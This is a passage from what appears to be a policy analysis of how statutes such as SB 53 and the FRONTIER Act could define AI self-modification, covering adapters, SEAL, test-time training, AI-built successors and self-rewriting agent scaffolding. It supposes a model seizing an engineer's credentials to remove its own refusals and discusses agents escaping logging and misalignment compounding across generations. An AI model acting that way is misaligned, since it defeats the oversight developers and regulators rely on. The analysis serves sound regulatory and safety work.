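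If a statute says that a system may not modify "itself", a developer could argue that a system that edits a copy of its weights has modified something else, because the original model is unchanged. This argument is weak once the copy replaces the original, but stronger when the result is a new model, such as a successor trained by the system.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights file. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced.

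Most of a model's weights belong to large grids of numbers called matrices. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16,777,216 entries. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of the same shape as W, and the model then behaves as if its matrix were

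W' = W + BA

The number 16 is the adapter's rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of new values as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. Here that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million values.

That percentage is a poor measure of the size of the change. The product BA can change all 16.8 million entries, though only in patterns that 131,072 numbers can describe. In Hu and colleagues' tests, models with adapters performed about as well as fully fine-tuned ones. A statute that exempted changes to "less than 1 per cent of the weights" would exempt many adapters that thoroughly change a model's behaviour.

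An operator can keep the adapter in its own file and apply it while the model runs, or merge it by adding BA to W once and saving the result. Apart from rounding, the model's outputs are the same either way.

A law on changing "the model weights" clearly covers merging an adapter into the model, because merging changes the stored numbers. It is less clear whether the law covers an adapter that is kept separate. California's SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "in a frontier model" that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. An adapter's numbers come from training and help determine the outputs, but a defendant could argue that they are outside the model and that the model's own numbers are unchanged. A regulator or a civil court would probably reject this argument, since merging the adapter would change nothing that a user could see. A criminal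 court might accept it, because courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

The phrase about training leaves another gap. Zhang and Li's model wrote its edits as adapters, using a program rather than training. Read literally, SB 53 would not treat those numbers as model weights until they were merged. A drafter could close both gaps by covering any numerical parameter that the system loads and applies, whether or not training produced it.

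The drawback of the wider wording is that a reporting rule would cover every adapter, regardless of who or what made it. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapters therefore take up so little storage that a company can give one to every customer, and the rule would cover all of them.

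### SEAL

The best-known system in which a model helps to update its own weights is SEAL, built at MIT and described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025). When the model reads a factual passage, it writes a "self-edit" that lists the passage's implications. For puzzles, the self-edit gives instructions for the update, such as how to vary the examples and how fast to learn. A script then fine-tunes an adapter according to the self-edit and tests the adapted model.

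An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For factual texts, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The script tested them all, kept the one that led to the best score for each passage, and fine-tuned the model to write more like those. The researchers ran this process twice.

They tested a 7-billion-weight model on questions about passages that it could no longer see:

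| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No update | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the passage alone | 33.5% |
| Adding the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Adding implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| Adding the model's own implications, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

On a set of visual puzzles, the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. However, the test had only eight puzzles, the researchers had picked ones that the model could solve with the right settings, and settings designed by people reached 100 per cent.

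Human choices also mattered a good deal for the factual texts. When the researchers asked for rewritten versions of the passage instead of implications, the model scored 49.4 per cent before any outer loop, higher than it had scored after two rounds of the loop with the original request. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let a model design this request itself. Its best result was 45.1 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for the strongest human-written request, and its designs soon became very similar.

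SEAL's model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it absorbed new ones, so its answers about them got worse, although its performance never collapsed completely. Zweiger and colleagues consider the method computationally demanding because each test of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds and a round needs 750 tests, which take about six hours on two high-end GPUs. That is more computation than other ways of scoring a model's output require, but many university laboratories could afford it.

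SEAL's model writes text, and a script with write access uses that text to update the model's weights. A definition that required the AI system itself to write to its weights would therefore exclude SEAL. One that covered any system whose output determines its own update would include SEAL, along with most reinforcement learning.

SEAL also makes two kinds of change. The first is an adapter update that the model largely designs, but SEAL applies it to a cloned copy and, as Zhang and Li point out, discards it after each episode. The second comes from the outer loop, which permanently changes the model but looks like ordinary reinforcement learning. A rule limited to lasting changes would therefore cover only the second, more conventional kind.

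### Learning during use

Separating training from use is a convention that some recent models do not follow. In test-time training, a model keeps updating a subset of its weights as it processes input. Researchers call the updated weights "fast weights" and the fixed ones "slow weights".

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses matrices already in the model as fast weights. The model processes a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens with the current matrices, updates them with one training step on that chunk, and uses the updated matrices for the next chunk. A document of 128,000 tokens therefore involves 125 to 250 updates to each matrix.

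These weight updates serve as memory. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that compresses what it reads into its weights, which made it 2.7 times faster than a standard design at 128,000 tokens. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) treats fast weights as memory that belongs to a single sequence of text. Used this way, they resemble the session state that Ren and colleagues exclude from self-improvement. Yet Feng and colleagues' fast weights are also numerical parameters that training has adjusted, so they fit SB 53's definition. A company's assistant that keeps a long contract in fast weights therefore modifies its weights many times, while keeping the same contract in its prompt would change none of them.

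Continual learning makes such updates permanent. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) presents a model that receives a stream of texts and, for each one, writes out which of its layers to update. A training step then stores the text in those layers. The model cannot look the texts up later, so its weights must hold everything it has learned. If many customers share one copy, one customer's document could affect the answers all the others get.

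Forgetting matters to the legal definition because training a model on one task can weaken behaviour it learned earlier. The method in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) has the original model generate new inputs from a few saved examples, records its predictions on them, and scales down any update that conflicts with those predictions. Across five models and four benchmarks, it reduced forgetting more than existing methods but did not eliminate it. A trained refusal to help with dangerous requests is also learned behaviour, so an update meant to teach a model a price list could presumably weaken it. A definition of self-modification that depended on the purpose of a change would not cover this side effect.

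A rule could exclude fast weights by covering only changes that outlast a session. Drafters would have to define "session", since an agent may work on one task for weeks.

### The weight clauses of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte of California, has almost the same clause on unauthorised modification of weights as SB 53, but does not require death or bodily injury to result. It also defines "model weight" much as SB 53 does, so it has the same problem with adapters.

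The missing condition makes a large practical difference. Suppose a model gets hold of an engineer's credentials and fine-tunes away its own refusals, and the developer notices the next day. Under SB 53's weight clause, the developer has nothing to report until somebody is hurt, although another clause, such as the one on models that deceive their developers, might require a report. If somebody is hurt, the state also has to show that the modification caused the injury, which is difficult when the unmodified model might have given the same bad advice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred. Failure to report could cost it up to $1 million a day.

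The federal clause is broad in other ways, because the bill does not define "unauthorized". An engineer who fine-tunes the wrong version of a model without the required sign-off may have caused a critical safety incident. A hobbyist who downloads an open model and retrains it in breach of the licence may have caused one too, because the incident clause, unlike the bill's duty to secure weights, is not limited to "nonpublic" weights. This breadth is tolerable because the consequence is a confidential report to an official at the Department of Commerce.

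Neither clause would cover Zhang and Li's experiment even if the model were large enough to count as a frontier model, which it almost certainly is not. The clauses concern tampering, and the researchers had authorised everything the model did. For the same reason, they would not cover a developer that lets its model rewrite itself every night.

### Ability, permission and act

A definition of self-modification can depend on whether a system is able to write to its own weights, is permitted to, or has done so, and each test requires different records.

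| Basis | Example wording | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "An AI system able to alter its own weights" | Account settings, network rules, the results of tests in which auditors try to write to the files |
| Permission | "A change that no authorised person has approved" | Dated approvals, their scope, a list of the people entitled to give them |
| Act | "An AI system altered its own weights" | Access logs, fingerprints of the weight files before and after |

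Auditors can check whether a model is able to change its weights without understanding the model, but a rule based on that ability would be over-inclusive. A coding agent running on a laptop where its own openly released weights are stored can usually overwrite them, like any other file on the disk. The rule would also miss SEAL, whose model neither has nor needs write access. A different provision of the FRONTIER Act comes close to regulating ability. Under it, a developer that enables "a new fine-tuning capability" may have to assess the risks and publish a report, even if no customer has used the capability yet.

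What an agent is permitted to do often differs from what it is able to do. Company policy may forbid an agent to change the weights while its account still lets it do so, and a security review should find this gap. A definition based only on permission would also let the company make every change lawful with a one-line policy, because the company writes the permissions.

Proof of a change to the weights usually starts with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different string. If a developer records the fingerprint at release, anyone with the file can later check whether it is the same. The fingerprint doesn't show who made a change or whether the change matters. An access log can help show who made it, provided that AI agents have their own accounts and cannot edit the log. If an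 agent works under an engineer's login, its actions will be logged as the engineer's.

Fingerprints also miss some changes made with the techniques above. A separate adapter leaves the original file's fingerprint intact, so the records have to cover every file the server loads. Test-time training changes numbers in memory without changing any files. False alarms are possible too. Hu and colleagues note that an operator can undo a merge by subtracting BA, but Zhang and Li's system, for example, rounds the merged weights to 16 bits, so subtraction may not restore the original weights exactly. The fingerprint would then differ even though the model behaved practically the same.

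Zhang and Li store each accepted edit as a short program together with the resulting adapter. This record is more useful than a fingerprint because a person can read the edit, run it again or reverse it. A statute could require developers to keep such records for any change that an AI system writes.

A criminal offence is probably best defined as writing to the weights without permission, because a prosecutor can prove both the act and the lack of permission from records. The ability to write to the weights is a better basis for a security duty, such as a requirement to deny agents' accounts access to the weights of frontier models.

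### Why objectives are hard to locate

Fingerprints can prove that a model's weights have changed. Khanna's bill would also ban changes to a model's "core objectives", which fingerprints cannot prove because the weights do not store objectives separately.

Fan and colleagues' experiment shows the difficulty with a much simpler tendency, reasoning on and on without finishing an answer. In one session, the model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers. It tried edits in a late layer, where the difference was large, and they made things worse. It then weakened the same kind of difference by 5 per cent in two matrices of an early layer, and accuracy rose by about one point. In the session with the best result, it instead raised one set of values by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. Both edits made the model more likely to finish. An investigator could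 not point to a single place where the model stored its tendency to ramble, and "core objectives" are surely more complicated.

A model can locate something in the weights when it stands out. The researchers also damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of one matrix with noise, and the undamaged model found the matrix because its largest value was 1,397 times the typical one. But the model's repair also altered 19 healthy matrices and restored accuracy to only 33 per cent, whereas repairing the damaged matrix alone would have restored it to 55 per cent. An objective that had shifted during fine-tuning would leave no such outlier.

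The same weights also affect many behaviors, which is why SEAL forgets old passages as it learns new ones. Any self-directed update could therefore violate a ban that covers accidental changes to objectives. Limiting the ban to intended changes would require a prosecutor to prove what the model intended.

A legislature could define core objectives as written ones, such as those in a system prompt, a reward program or a published specification. Engineers can log changes to these, but the rule would miss a model whose written instructions stayed the same while its weights changed. The legislature could instead define a change of objectives by behaviour, using a fixed set of tests before and after each update. Zhang and Li's hidden problems show that a separate program can run such tests without showing them to the model. But those were maths problems with correct answers. For tests of objectives,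 somebody would have to decide which choices reveal a core objective and how large a difference in those choices counts as a change. The statute, or an agency acting under it, would have to state that figure before anyone could know whether they had complied.

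## AI work on training pipelines and successor models

A law that only forbade a model to change its own weights would not cover a model that helps train its replacement, because the first model's weights would not change. AI developers now use models at every stage of the training pipeline, though much more at some stages than at others. Most figures on this use come from the developers, who have commercial reasons to make their models look useful.

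### Data and grading

A model can influence its successor by writing or choosing the successor's training data. For example, a developer might have one model write thousands of worked maths problems, use a second to discard the bad ones, and train a new model on the rest. Researchers call such examples synthetic data. They influence the new model directly, because training adjusts its weights to make similar text more likely.

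A model that grades answers for reinforcement learning influences the successor model almost as directly. Training strengthens whatever the grader scores highly, so a grader that favors confident answers even when they are wrong will tend to produce an overconfident successor.

Training data and grading can together reinforce a habit in AI models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, over several generations starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, though no failed test had revealed the cause. The company had rewarded a playful style in a single "Nerdy" personality setting, and some rewarded answers contained the creatures. Later training can spread such a habit beyond the original setting, especially if developers reuse the models' answers as training examples.

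Goblins are harmless, but a less visible trait could presumably spread the same way. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person or a model intended the change, so a definition of self-modification that required intent would not cover it.

### Training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the figure conservative, partly because ordinary software, rather than people, wrote some of the remaining lines. But the figure covers the whole codebase, so a regulator can't use it to determine how much of the training code Claude wrote. It is also a poor guide to productivity. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but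 Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures are self-reported as well, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

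Google has reported a much smaller gain in the training of a real product. It used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, which the company presented in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer first supplies instructions, some initial code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores code. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

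1. It takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into prompts.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best programs that work correctly go into the database.

Google applied this loop to a matrix multiplication operation used in training Gemini. Chips multiply very large matrices in smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size, while the evaluator timed each candidate on real chips. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, the resulting rule made the operation 23 per cent faster on average than the rule experts had designed. Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent, which implies that the operation takes up about a twentieth of it.

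These numbers also come from the company itself. The white paper says the search took days instead of several months of engineering, but the announcement says it replaced weeks of work.

The new rule affects Gemini's successor only indirectly. It changes how the chips divide up a calculation but not the calculation itself, so the next model should be practically the same and arrive slightly sooner. Other code affects the next model far more directly. Changing one line in the program that computes rewards could alter what the model learns to do, but that line would count the same as any other in a tally of merged lines.

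### Architectures, experiments and training runs

A model's architecture is its layout, including the number of layers and the calculations in each. It determines which weights exist. If the architecture changes, nobody can compare the old and new weights number by number.

There is less public evidence about this step. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report, credits the agent with advancing "neural network building blocks" and synthetic data generation, but doesn't say which Gemini models benefited. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a more detailed example. Researchers gave AlphaEvolve a script for a simple probe, a small classifier that reads a large model's internal activity, for instance to detect misuse, and let it search for better designs. They typically designed the test environment, ran a short search, checked the results on measures that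 AlphaEvolve was not optimising, worked out why those measures lagged behind, and ran a longer search.

People therefore did much of the work, and the probes don't change Gemini's weights. But an agent built on Gemini helped design a monitor for Gemini, and a legislator might well care more about that than about a faster way to multiply matrices.

Developers also use agents to run experiments. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

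Anthropic's agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An experiment changes a successor only if a person or program uses its result in the next training run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

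That ratio measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point, that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

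An OpenAI model has also run part of another model's training. The company launched three models together in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship and Luna as the cheapest to run. Before the launch, a researcher asked Sol to carry out Luna's post-training, the stage after pre-training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol had to find suitable settings, choose the chips, start the training script and check that it ran properly.

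OpenAI employee Jason Liu later clarified that most of the settings already existed, because the company had used them to post-train Sol. Sol adapted them to Luna, a smaller model. Liu thought this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two more weeks. Sol changed Luna's weights about as directly as one model can change another's, although people had made most of the choices that shaped the result.

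### Deciding what to train

Developers say that people still make the main decisions. OpenAI says that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of the text its research agents produce, but that fraction is a poor measure of the agents' influence because a decision to train a different kind of model may take one sentence.

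Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. The results suggest that models are improving, but not that they choose better than researchers do.

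Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent's judgement over a whole research project. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so it could not find the answers online. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a budget for chips, and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version.

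Both graders rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering, except for one software fault that they needed human help to resolve. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

The agents' research judgement was much worse. They began with reasonable hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent looked for signals inside a model that would show when its input data had changed in character. After a few failed, it concluded that no usable signal existed, which the grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Neither agent spent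 even half its budget for model use.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. The difference matters because if AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use them as graders to train models to produce it.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The team also discloses that some of its core members had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team did release its reviews and logs, although one paper's detailed logs remain private until the original is public. It repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol spent its whole budget for model use in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same weaknesses.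 The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

Kirgis and colleagues and Anthropic broadly agree about what current models can do, but may disagree about how much it matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company could speed up development a great deal even while its models still had poor judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

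### Is a successor "self"?

Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a successor counts as "self". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), in a short item on Anthropic's figures, describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems that "build, test and improve themselves", then says the likely result is more sophisticated "successors". A court that consulted news reports for the ordinary meaning would find support for either reading.

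A developer might train a new model every six months from random starting weights and never update an old one, with each model writing most of the data and code for the next.

On the narrow view, self-modification covers only changes to the same weights. This fits the ordinary meaning of "self" and suits a criminal offence, because a prosecutor can compare files. But the developer in the example would never be responsible for self-modification, even if its models eventually did all the work. That would meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

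A supporter of the narrow view could reply that a new model triggers its own duties. SB 53, for instance, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying one. But Rep. George Whitesides's office points out that the most advanced systems at the largest laboratories are not always public. A developer could use an unreleased model to train a second, and the second to train a third, before it had to publish a transparency report on any of them.

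Edited copies are also a problem for the narrow view. A statute could cover any weights that began as a copy of the old ones, but it would still not cover a developer that starts from random weights.

The lineage view counts any model that the system helps to train, so it would cover the developer in the example as soon as one model contributed to the next. It also matches Google's own description of its work. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper says that Gemini "optimizes its own training process", although the Gemini model that proposed the code presumably has different weights from the later one that benefited from it.

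Lineage matters because traits can pass from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. OpenAI's goblins are a trivial example of a trait that grew this way.

The difficulty is how much the word "helps" covers. According to Google DeepMind's 2026 report, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. On a literal reading, Klarna's model would then be part of Gemini's "self". The small model in the SEAL experiments would also be part of GPT-4.1's "self", since GPT-4.1 wrote training text for one version of it. The word could even cover chatbot answers that people post online, since these may end up in a rival's training data.

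A drafter could limit the lineage to models from one developer. This would exclude Klarna, but two companies could then use their models to train each other's without being covered. The drafter could instead require a *material* contribution, but would have to say how to measure it. Sol clearly made a material contribution to the training of Luna, a smaller model from the same family released alongside it. Luna isn't a successor in the sense of replacing or surpassing Sol, but the lineage view should probably cover it anyway, since the same method could train a stronger model.

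Under the activity view, a law drops the word "self" and regulates AI systems' work on AI research and development, regardless of which model results. H.R. 10180 takes this approach. It would cover the developer in the example, as well as Luna and Klarna's model, without requiring anyone to decide whether two models were the same. A developer could not avoid coverage by renaming a model or starting from random weights.

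This view has two weaknesses. First, it misses some changes that are plainly self-modification. A model that used stolen credentials to remove its own refusals would hardly be doing research and development, so a statute would still need a separate rule on tampering, perhaps using the narrow definition. Second, "AI research and development" covers very different kinds of work. A company whose agents resembled those of Kirgis and colleagues could truthfully say either that AI did all its engineering or that people still did all the research that mattered.

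A list of activities would help with the second problem. OpenAI already classifies its agents' work using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A regulator could ask for a separate account of each phase. Deciding should get the most attention, even if it produces the least text.

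The activity view seems the best of the three for a reporting rule, because it concerns work that developers can describe and doesn't depend on a theory of identity. It is a much worse basis for a ban. A broad ban would outlaw current practice at the leading laboratories, and a developer might comply with a ban on only fully automated development by keeping one person in the process who approved whatever the models proposed.

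### Compilers, hyperparameter search and synthetic data

Critics can object that a rule covering the pipeline would be far too broad, since developers have automated parts of it for decades. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip and often rewrites it to run faster. Hyperparameter search tries many combinations of training settings, such as how fast the model learns, and keeps the best one. Research on programs that automatically improve other programs goes back to the 1980s, according to the white paper. All of this can affect the next model, but few people would call any of it self-improvement.

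The simplest reply is to limit the rule to work by general-purpose AI models, so that it excludes ordinary compilers and search programs. This limit can look arbitrary, because an AI model and an ordinary tool sometimes make the same change. For example, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and a conventional design tool independently found the same improvement.

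The distinction between design tools and general-purpose models is still defensible, because a design tool does one narrow job, while a general-purpose model may also write the training data and grade the answers. A legislature that wants to know how much of the pipeline general-purpose models have taken over has a reason to count their work separately.

Drafters could also exclude programs that only choose among options a person has set, such as ordinary hyperparameter search, which picks values from a range. When AlphaEvolve looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, it changed the ranges themselves, added new settings, and rewrote parts of the program that defined success and searched for solutions. The task was mathematical and did not involve training a language model, but it shows how a program can change the limits of a search instead of working within them. A developer could get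 around this exclusion by setting very wide limits, so an agency would have to examine what the program was free to change.

A statute could also exclude changes that only affect speed or cost. This would exempt compilers and AlphaEvolve's rule for block sizes, neither of which is meant to alter how the next model behaves. But speed matters a great deal to recursive self-improvement. A single 1 per cent saving is trivial, but a hundred might not be, and exempting each one would hide the total. The statute could set a threshold for the total, such as a doubling in the pace of progress, but this would require agreement on how to measure it.

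Synthetic data is harder to exclude. Generating it is one of the most routine uses of AI in the pipeline, but also one of the most direct, because the new model learns from the text itself. An exemption for "routine" synthetic data would cover the kind of reuse that can spread a verbal habit from one model to the next. Requiring a person to approve every example would be impractical when a training set contains millions.

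A reporting rule should probably cover synthetic data in bulk. A developer could record which model wrote each batch, who or what chose the instructions for it, and which later models trained on it, and then report totals. If an unwanted trait appeared in a new model, investigators could use the records to look for its source. Some developers may not keep such records now. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, does not mention Sol's part in training Luna.

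## Whether agent scaffolding should be excluded

A law could cover weights and the training pipeline but exclude agent scaffolding. Agents change their scaffolding far more often than their weights, and most of these changes are trivial. But some experimental agents have more than doubled their scores on programming tests by rewriting their scaffolding without changing the model. Scaffolding also contains many of the controls that limit what an agent can do.

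### What agents write

An agent with computer access writes files during almost any job, and some of these files affect its later behavior more than others.

| What the agent writes | Example | What it changes later | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | A few lines that count the late invoices in a spreadsheet | Nothing, once the task is over | Minutes |
| Tool | A program that searches a company's code for a given function | What the agent can do whenever it calls the tool | One session, or until somebody deletes it |
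| Saved skill | Written steps for preparing a monthly report, perhaps with some code | How the agent does similar tasks | Until somebody deletes or replaces it |
| Memory file | A note that the user prefers metric units | Answers in later sessions with that user | Months or years |
| Instruction file | A rule to run the tests before saving any change | Every session in that project, including colleagues' sessions | As long as the project keeps the file |
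| Loop code | The rule that decides when the agent stops working | Everything the agent does | Until the next version |

Only the throwaway script leaves later behaviour unchanged, and only if nothing reads it again. If the agent leaves the script in a folder that it searches at the start of its next task, the script has become a tool. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds to check repairs that it could not check before. An inspector could not tell from the code alone whether the script was a throwaway.

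Some agents change their scaffolding without editing a stored file. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while the program is running. A restart would normally undo the change unless the agent also saves the new code. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own tools while working on a software fault. A definition that referred only to "stored code" would miss some of these changes.

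### The case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion can point out that scaffolding is ordinary software. A coding agent uses the same editor and programming language to fix a bug in its own search tool as it does to fix one in a billing program, though only the first fix could count as self-modification. To tell the two fixes apart, a company would have to work out which files the agent's scaffolding loads. At a company that sells AI agents, the product and the agent's own scaffolding may be the same code.

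A reporting rule that covered all scaffolding would also produce too many reports. Bobadilla-Suarez and his co-authors studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at OnCorps, the software company where they work. The sessions produced 1,211 saved changes in 23 code repositories. These were changes to the company's software, so perhaps none of them was self-modification, but under such a rule somebody would have had to check. If 10,000 companies each ran a hundred agents, and each agent saved one note a day, the regulator would receive a million reports a day, nearly all of them worthless.

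Scaffolding is also easier to supervise than weights, because people can read it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) keeps an agent's whole scaffolding in a code repository, where a reviewer can inspect each change before anyone tests the agent. Inspection shows how the change works, though it does not establish what the changed agent can do. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point in defence of research on scaffolding.

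Finally, the choice of model may matter more than the scaffolding around it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave the same scaffolding 55 real software faults to repair. It solved 44 to 49 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85 to 89 per cent with the stronger Claude Sonnet. Changing the feedback the agent received between attempts had no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to rule one out. *Darwin Gödel Machine* also concedes that better models have let engineers use simpler scaffolding on current programming tests. A regulator with few staff might therefore reasonably decide to monitor the models and ignore the scaffolding.

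### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The evidence against exclusion comes from experiments in which the model stayed fixed and the system rewrote its own agent code. The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is an early example from 2023. It starts with an "improver", a short program that takes another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own code to improve. In their notation, the first round is

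I₁ = I₀(û, I₀, L)

I₀ is the original improver, which appears twice because it is both the program doing the work and the program it works on. L is the language model, which never changes. The score û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of practice tasks. The next round applies I₁ to itself in the same way.

With GPT-4 as the model, average performance on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy data rose over one to three rounds. The researchers then tested an improver from the fourth round on five tasks not used in its development. It beat the original on all five, though the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

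These tests used the same model on different tasks. When the whole process was run with weaker models, average performance fell with both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs improved performance by at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 often generated reasonable ideas but wrote faulty code for them, and a faulty improver then made the next version worse.

Zelikman and colleagues did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed. They also doubted that STOP's scaffolding was better than what experts wrote by hand. Both judgements were fair in 2023. Later researchers have used "recursive self-improvement" more freely, so a court could not rely on experts' usage to decide whether a statute using that term covered scaffolding.

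### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 applied the idea to agents that repair software. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls as it produces more working offspring.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
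3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The original agent had a command line and an editor that could only replace whole files. Later versions wrote themselves an editor that could change single passages, and they began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. No person approved the individual changes. One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

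The researchers ran tests on SWE-bench, which contains real faults from public software projects, and Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages. They also tested the best scaffolding from each run with models that the run had not used for scoring.

| Test | Model | Original scaffolding | Rewritten scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (scored the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
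| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
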